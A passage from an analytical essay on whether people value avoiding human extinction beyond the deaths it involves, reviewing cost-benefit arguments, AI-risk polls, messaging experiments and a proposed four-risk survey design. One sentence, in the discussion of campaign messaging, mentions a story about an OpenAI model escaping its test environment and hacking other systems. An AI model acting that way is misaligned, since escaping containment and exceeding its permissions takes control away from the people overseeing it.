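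Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they will care less about the distant future and have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. If M rises to 1%, for instance, the 95% falls to about 60%. They make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the extinction risk. Most of what anyone would call prevention fits that exception, so the paradox probably matters only where people think a large risk would remain whatever they did.

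Counting only people's own survival can also make a dangerous technology look attractive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist count. In a simple case, someone with 40 years left who expected safe superintelligence to give them 400 would gain life expectancy at any extinction risk below 90%. Placing a large premium on preventing extinction, beyond the value of the individual lives lost, could reverse that judgment.

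### Paying for the future separately

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify far more spending on prevention even if extinction counts as no worse than the same number of individual deaths. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people, and estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. They think a $400 billion programme would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

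If the world has nine billion people, that lowers each American's risk by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points, and saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years. The resulting benefit is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans alive today.

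The weak point is Shulman and Thornley's estimate that spending would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is their own judgment. Per dollar, that is about 20 times the reduction that the first dollars would buy in Jones's baseline case, although their estimate also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Whether the deaths alone justify heavy spending therefore depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

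Shulman and Thornley oppose basing policy on a huge premium for future generations because it would demand sacrifices that most voters would reject. They treat the protection of future generations as a separate good. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. The refuge would save few people alive today, so it does badly when analysts count only personal safety. But citizens might pay for it out of moral commitment, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should include that willingness to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American, a figure used for illustration and not taken from a survey, would raise $1.65 billion a year.

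### Counting concern for others twice

Adding up what people would pay for their own safety could miss what they value beyond their own survival. A parent might pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves, and someone with little interest in living longer might still care about strangers abroad or want music and science to continue. The total could also include concern for bereaved relatives, which doesn't apply to extinction because they would die too. A worker who demands extra pay for a dangerous job, for example, may be thinking of the family who would grieve and lose an income.

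Adding what people would pay for the safety of others to a valuation of personal risk can count some values twice. Suppose two neighbours would each pay $100 for their own safety, and each cares about the other's welfare a fifth as much as their own. A safety measure would cost them $110 each. If an analyst counts only personal safety, the measure fails, because the benefits are $200 and the costs are $220. If the analyst adds $20 from each neighbour for the other's safety, the benefits rise to $240 and the measure passes. Yet it makes both neighbours worse off, since each loses $10 on balance and minds the other's loss. The measure passes only because the analyst counted their concern for each other's safety and left out their concern for each other's money.

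Shulman and Thornley accept this objection where the people who benefit also pay, but reply that it doesn't apply to future generations, who won't pay for refuges built now. The same reasoning should apply to foreigners whom an American programme protects at no cost to them. The objection is also weaker for a parent who cares about a child's survival but not about the child's spending, because no concern about the cost offsets the parent's concern for the benefit.

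The objection also does not apply to concern for culture, if people value culture for its own sake and not for anyone's welfare. Shulman and Thornley cite a legal precedent for counting a similar kind of value. In 1989, a US appeals court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

An analyst could still count future generations twice. If the premium of 0.6N exists because people care about later generations, the factor of 1.6 already includes those generations. Adding Jones's term for future people, or the payments for refuges, would count them again.

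## How much of the aversion to extinction do surveys about AI risk measure?

Surveys about AI risk measure very little of the aversion to extinction itself. They show that many people worry about AI ending humanity and want developers to take far less risk, but someone who cares only about the eight billion deaths could give almost all of the same answers. No published survey about AI appears to include a question comparing extinction with a smaller, more likely disaster that has the same expected deaths. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much of people's concern is about extinction itself and how much is about the deaths.

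### What different questions can reveal

Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction from AI is p and counts every death equally. If N people are alive and the extinction premium is E, the expected badness of the risk is p × (N + E). Pollsters usually ask about p alone, or about something that depends on the whole expression.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Could it reveal E? |
|---|---|---|
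| How likely is AI to cause extinction? | p | No |
| How worried are you about it? | p, N + E, temperament, the news | No, because p and E are mixed together |
| Should preventing it be a priority? | p, N + E, whether prevention works, what else needs attention | No, for the same reason |
| How much risk is acceptable? | N + E, what AI offers in return | Yes, with a matching question about a smaller disaster |
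| Would you give up benefits of AI to reduce the risk? | N + E, the size of the benefits | Yes, with a matching question about a smaller disaster |

Questions about acceptable risk and trade-offs are more promising because the researcher can state the probability, so the respondent's own guess matters less. Researchers still need to ask a matching question about the same number of deaths without extinction, because a single answer combines aversion to the deaths with any additional aversion to extinction.

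### Likelihood and worry

In October 2025 the Australian polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 people whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

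The surveys differ in country and date, but the wording could account for much of the gap. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might answer "no" to the Australian question and "somewhat concerned" to the American one. Neither answer would show how bad they think extinction would be.

News reports can blur the difference between likelihood and worry. Two outlets covered what seems to have been the same American poll on 16 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Common Dreams titled its report *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Seeing a moderate risk is a belief about likelihood, and someone can hold it without much fear.

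Worry can also change a lot while the premium stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals had probably come to think extinction more likely, or to trust AI companies less. It is hard to believe that they had come to see extinction as a much greater loss while conservatives had not.

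Some questions don't specify how bad the outcome would be. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, but "harm" could mean anything from one injury to the death of everyone. In an American survey published in 2019, the AI governance research organisation GovAI defined a global risk as one that could significantly affect at least 10% of the world's population, which includes recessions as well as extinction.

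Other questions combine extinction with a different outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. The organisers asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose average answer was 16.2% and median 5%. The average at Harvard was 50.5% before the event, though people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. Even accurate answers would be hard to use for measuring the premium, because permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. People who dread it may care about humanity's future without regarding extinction as worse than the same number of individual deaths.

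*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has a better format because it measures the likelihood of extinction separately from its badness. Respondents use one slider, from 0% to 100%, to rate the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two. They use another to rate how "impactful" extinction would be for society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". But like Schubert's 7-point scale, a scale that ends at "catastrophic" can't show whether people consider extinction worse than the same number of individual deaths. The second slider also starts at "negligible", so careless respondents who never move it could be recorded as thinking extinction would have a negligible impact.

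In 2023, YouGov asked people how likely AI was to end the human race, and asked those who didn't call this impossible how concerned they were. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. An analyst could also use data like these to help separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad they think it would be, by comparing the concern of people who gave the same likelihood. Some of the remaining differences might reflect how much worse people consider extinction than the same number of individual deaths, but some would reflect that anxious people worry more.

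Agreement that extinction is a priority is just as ambiguous. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed the public about the statement that year. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed objected to the comparison, and one said war and pandemics were a much bigger issue to the everyday person. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who reject the comparison might still support action on AI. They might also think extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves but doubt that AI could cause it.

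### As safe as flying

Asking people how much risk they would accept should measure their aversion to extinction better, because they can set a limit without first deciding how dangerous AI is. The best-known example is the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expect AI systems to "meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation". Noetel, who worked on the survey, puts that standard at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year.

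Noetel argues that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than this standard, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. These multiples come from forecasts rather than from the survey. He writes that expert forecasters, including people with good records in prediction tournaments, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%.

The article doesn't set out the calculation, but it probably works as follows. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. Over the 75 years to 2100, that makes 45 million expected deaths. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the average catastrophe must kill 2.25 billion people. The same steps with 30,000 and 12% give 2.8 billion. Averages like these would result if, for example, three-quarters of the catastrophes killed a tenth of humanity and the rest killed everyone.

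If this reconstruction is right, the multiples compare only expected deaths, and extinction counts for no more than the people it kills. Anyone who considers extinction worse than the same number of individual deaths should think the gap is even larger than Noetel says.

The same arithmetic turns the aviation standard into a limit on extinction. Suppose AI may cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year worldwide and that extinction is the only way it kills. If only deaths count, the tolerated yearly chance of extinction is 150 divided by eight billion, or about 1 in 53 million. Someone who also has a premium might apply the standard to the total badness:

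tolerated yearly chance = 150 / (N + E)

| Extinction premium | Tolerated yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 53 million |
| 4.8 billion deaths | 1 in 85 million |
| 72 billion deaths | 1 in 533 million |
| 500 trillion deaths (Sagan's estimate) | 1 in 3.3 trillion |

People in all four rows could agree that AI should be at least as safe as flying. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show how many people belong in each row, or whether people want a stricter limit for extinction than for accidents that kill the same number on average. The phrase "meet or exceed" makes this harder to find out because it groups people who would accept the aviation standard with people who want a much stricter one.

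The right translation may not be 1 in 53 million, even for someone with no premium. If living with AI for a year counts as one flight, the limit is 1 in 30 million. If every conversation with a chatbot counts as a flight, someone who has 300 conversations a year would be accepting a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Respondents are unlikely to have worked through this. Most probably chose their answer to express that AI should be very safe.

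*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists numerical limits from other industries. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per plant per year, and "unacceptable" above one in 10,000. Developers of the most advanced AI more often use capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a system reaches a set level of ability. Some researchers want the public to help decide what risk is acceptable. If that happens, regulators will need to know whether people want a limit near 1 in 53 million or one thousands of times stricter.

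For now the difference has little practical effect, because current estimates are far above both limits. Growiec and Prettner cite forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. Spread evenly over 75 years, those three points are 0.04% a year, roughly 21,000 times the limit for someone who counts only deaths.

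Researchers could make SARA's question informative by asking how often people would tolerate an AI accident that kills a million people, and then how often they would tolerate extinction. A person who counts only deaths should tolerate extinction 1/8,000 as often. An even lower tolerance would suggest an extinction premium or catastrophe aversion.

### Waiting for safer AI

Noetel reports that 80% of Australians surveyed in SARA would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI if it reduced catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

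Both answers are reasonable even for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the same number of individual deaths. If "catastrophic" means that everyone dies, the reduction in risk prevents 360 million expected deaths. A 10-year delay would lead to more deaths than that only if advanced AI could save over 36 million people a year, more than half of all current deaths. For a 50-year delay with the same reduction in risk, the threshold is 7.2 million a year, which is a less extreme assumption because cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year.

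The 50-year question could therefore help identify people who place a premium on avoiding extinction, provided researchers also asked what benefits they expect from AI. Someone who thinks AI would save 20 million lives a year and still wants to wait 50 years can't be minimising deaths. But many supporters of waiting probably expect much less from AI, or dislike how quickly it is changing their lives and would welcome a delay even without a catastrophic risk.

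### Twenty more years of life

Another SARA result looks much more like evidence of a premium. Half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, the average person has 40 years left, and everyone would get the extra 20. Refusing the offer leaves humanity with 320 billion years of life (8 billion people × 40 years). Accepting it gives a 99% chance of 480 billion, or about 475 billion in expectation. The offer therefore adds about 155 billion expected years of life, not counting the benefit of solving climate change.

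For a person who values each year equally, refusing makes sense only if 1% of E is worth more than 155 billion years, so E must exceed 15.5 trillion years of life. At 40 years per death, that is about 388 billion deaths, or 48 times the present population. If their answers are taken literally, half of the respondents would have premiums far above the 4.8 billion needed to find extinction uniquely bad in Schubert's experiments.

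There are simpler explanations. People may not want to gamble with strangers' lives, whatever the odds. They may doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or picture the additional 20 years as years of frailty. They may also have taken "catastrophic" to mean something much less severe than extinction.

A survey could check this by asking people whether they would take a medical treatment with a 99% chance of adding 20 years to their life and a 1% chance of killing them. If they refuse, caution about risk is enough to explain their answer about AI, without a premium on extinction. Another group could consider the same bargain for humanity, but with a disaster that kills a random 80% of people instead of extinction. A 1.25% chance of that disaster has the same expected number of deaths as a 1% chance of extinction. If people accepted the first risk but refused the second, the premium would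 be a much better explanation.

The refusals also make it harder to take the aviation standard literally. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. A 1% risk of extinction is more than 500,000 times the yearly limit of 1 in 53 million. The risk people consider acceptable seems to depend heavily on whether the question mentions the benefits.

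### Safety or innovation

Most surveys are vaguer about what people would have to give up for safety. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In SARA, 72% of Australians thought the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Neither question specifies how much innovation people would lose. One of the researchers on an earlier SARA survey wrote in the discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks* that they did not know whether making the trade-offs more prominent would have changed the answers.

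Even the number of options can make a large difference to survey results. Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, an Australian campaign report from 2026, found that 69% of respondents supported strict regulation when they had only two choices. When they could also choose balanced rules, 36% chose strict rules and 53% chose balanced ones.

Choice experiments are better at measuring trade-offs. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one conducted in seven countries. Participants compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, and applied either nationally or internationally. On the whole, people preferred the proposals aimed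 at safety. But "AI harms" could mean discrimination, accidents or extinction, so the preference can't show how they judge any particular number of deaths.

An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered a conjoint experiment on AI systems that manage traffic. Respondents weigh safety outcomes against data collection, and the experiment tests whether thinking about trade-offs changes what people say is important. Traffic safety involves small numbers of deaths, so the results could help measure the bend in f at that scale, but not E.

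| Study | What people weigh | Does the size of the disaster vary? | Extinction against matched deaths? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, delay | Time against catastrophic risk | No | No | 80% support waiting 10 years |
| SARA, longer lives | Benefits against a 1% catastrophic risk | No | No | Half refuse |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Safety against innovation | No | No | Most prefer safety |
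| An and Zhu | Traffic safety against data collection | Within traffic safety only | No | Registered design |

Future experiments should probably treat benefits as carefully as risks. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, describes research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's views of AI applications more than fears about safety or harm. If an experiment paired extinction with one benefit and a smaller disaster with another, people might respond to the difference in benefits, and researchers could mistake this for an extra aversion to extinction.

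### What gets people's attention

Campaigners have also tested which warnings about AI make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

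Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The method gives only relative scores, so the lowest-scoring message might still move people. How much a message moves them depends on how likely the danger seems and whether they think a petition would help, as well as on how bad the danger would be. A higher score for jobs therefore doesn't mean that people care more about jobs than about everyone dying. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one can shift the theme's average. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist.

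One of the researchers' explanations is that people avoid reminders of death, so a warning that everyone will die may make them stop listening. If so, someone could ignore a message about extinction because the thought is unbearable, and such messages might become less effective the worse people think extinction would be.

Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, even though both themes involve deaths on a huge scale. This is more likely because weapons of mass destruction are familiar than because people mind mass killing more than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people in 1983 could imagine nuclear war because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. People have no similar experience to help them imagine an AI system ending humanity.

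A larger set of experiments, with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more afraid of catastrophes, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But people remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

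People could rank these concerns in this order whatever premium they place on extinction. AI already makes biased decisions, while many people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely or far away. Someone with a premium of trillions of deaths might still spend more time worrying about losing their job next year, just as a parent may think more about school fees than about the small chance that their child will die.

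More recent tests support similar advice for campaigners. The American consultancy Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and mentioned catastrophes only at the end. Starting with jobs may be good campaigning, but that doesn't mean people care more about jobs than about humanity's survival.

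### Four risks with the same expected deaths

A survey could separate the premium from the deaths by asking people to compare four risks over the next ten years. Each has 80 million expected deaths and gives every person a 1% chance of dying:

- 80 million people die in separate incidents, for certain.
- There is a 10% chance that one catastrophe kills 800 million people.
- There is a 1.25% chance that one catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, after which the survivors recover.
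- There is a 1% chance that everyone dies.

Someone who cared only about their own survival would pay the same to remove any of them, so differences between people's answers must come from something else. With f(n) again for the badness of n deaths in one event, the expected badness of the four risks is:

80 million × f(1)

0.1 × f(800 million)

0.0125 × f(6.4 billion)

0.01 × (f(8 billion) + E)

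The table shows how four people would judge the risks. The first two count every death equally, and the last two use the curve f(n) = n^γ. Each figure is the equivalent number of separate deaths, in millions.

| Risk | Deaths only | Premium of 4.8 billion | γ of 0.84, no premium | γ of 1.1, no premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million separate deaths | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% chance of 800 million | 80 | 80 | 3.0 | 621 |
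| 1.25% chance of 6.4 billion | 80 | 80 | 2.2 | 765 |
| 1% chance of all 8 billion | 80 | 128 | 2.1 | 782 |

Comparing the three risks that humanity survives identifies f, and comparing the 1.25% chance of 6.4 billion deaths with the 1% chance of extinction identifies E. The curvature of f has little effect on the second comparison because the death tolls are so close. A γ of 0.84 makes the extinction risk look about 3.5% less bad than the other risk, and a γ of 1.1 makes it look about 2% worse.

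This design is also more sensitive than the three-outcome question, which has a threshold of 4.8 billion deaths. For a person who counts every death equally, any premium on extinction makes the risk of extinction worse than the other three risks.

To estimate the size of the premium, researchers could raise the probability of the smaller catastrophe until the respondent thinks it is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. If that happens at probability q, and every death counts equally, the premium is:

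E = 100 × q × 6.4 billion − 8 billion

An answer of 2% implies a premium of 4.8 billion deaths, and an answer of 5% implies 24 billion. Some people might say that even the certain death of 6.4 billion people would be better than a 1% chance of extinction. Their premium must be above 632 billion, but the question can't measure how far above. To measure a premium as large as Sagan's 500 trillion, the question would have to use a chance of extinction of about 1 in 78,000 or less, and people find such small probabilities very hard to judge.

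### Where the design could fail

Many people may treat 1.25% and 1% as the same chance. They would then compare 6.4 billion deaths with eight billion and call extinction worse, even if they gave extinction no extra weight beyond the number of deaths. Writing the chances as 10 in 800 and 8 in 800 might help a little.

A better safeguard is a control question with the same probabilities and smaller death tolls, such as whether a 1.25% chance of 640 million deaths is better or worse than a 1% chance of 800 million. Humanity survives in both cases, so a preference must come from the bend in f or from a failure to use the probabilities. If 60% of people thought the risk of 800 million deaths was worse, and 80% thought extinction was worse in the original pair, the additional 20 percentage points would be evidence of a premium. If the shares were equal, the original result would not be evidence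 of one.

The certain loss of 80 million lives creates a different problem because, as in the accident studies, people might prefer the 10% chance of 800 million deaths just to keep the chance that nobody dies. Adding an option with a 10% chance of 800 million separate deaths would solve this, because people could then compare two gambles with the same odds.

All the deaths should also have the same cause, so that researchers don't mistake dread of AI for an extinction premium. But 80 million separate deaths from AI are hard to picture. The survey might have to describe ten years of errors by medical systems and self-driving cars, and respondents may find this less believable than one large disaster.

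Disbelief in recovery would make the premium look too small, as it can in the three-outcome question. If d is the chance that the survivors of the 6.4 billion deaths eventually die out, and leaving aside their later deaths, the gap between the two risks for someone who counts deaths equally shrinks to:

0.01 × E × (1 − 1.25d)

The gap halves if d is 40% and disappears if d is 80%. The limit for the three-outcome question was 50%, so this design can tolerate more doubt. Researchers should still ask respondents afterwards whether they believed in the recovery.

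The hardest problem may be how to describe that recovery. Without a description, some people will assume that 6.4 billion deaths would end humanity anyway, but including one may change people's answers by drawing attention to later generations, as Schubert's reminder did. Researchers could give one group no description, tell another only that the population would return to its former size, and tell a third about both the recovery and the people who would die. If the estimated premium were similar in all three groups, researchers could reasonably treat it as a value people already held. If it appeared only in the groups told about the recovery, they would still have to find out whether the description had corrected a false belief about the survivors or suggested the answer.
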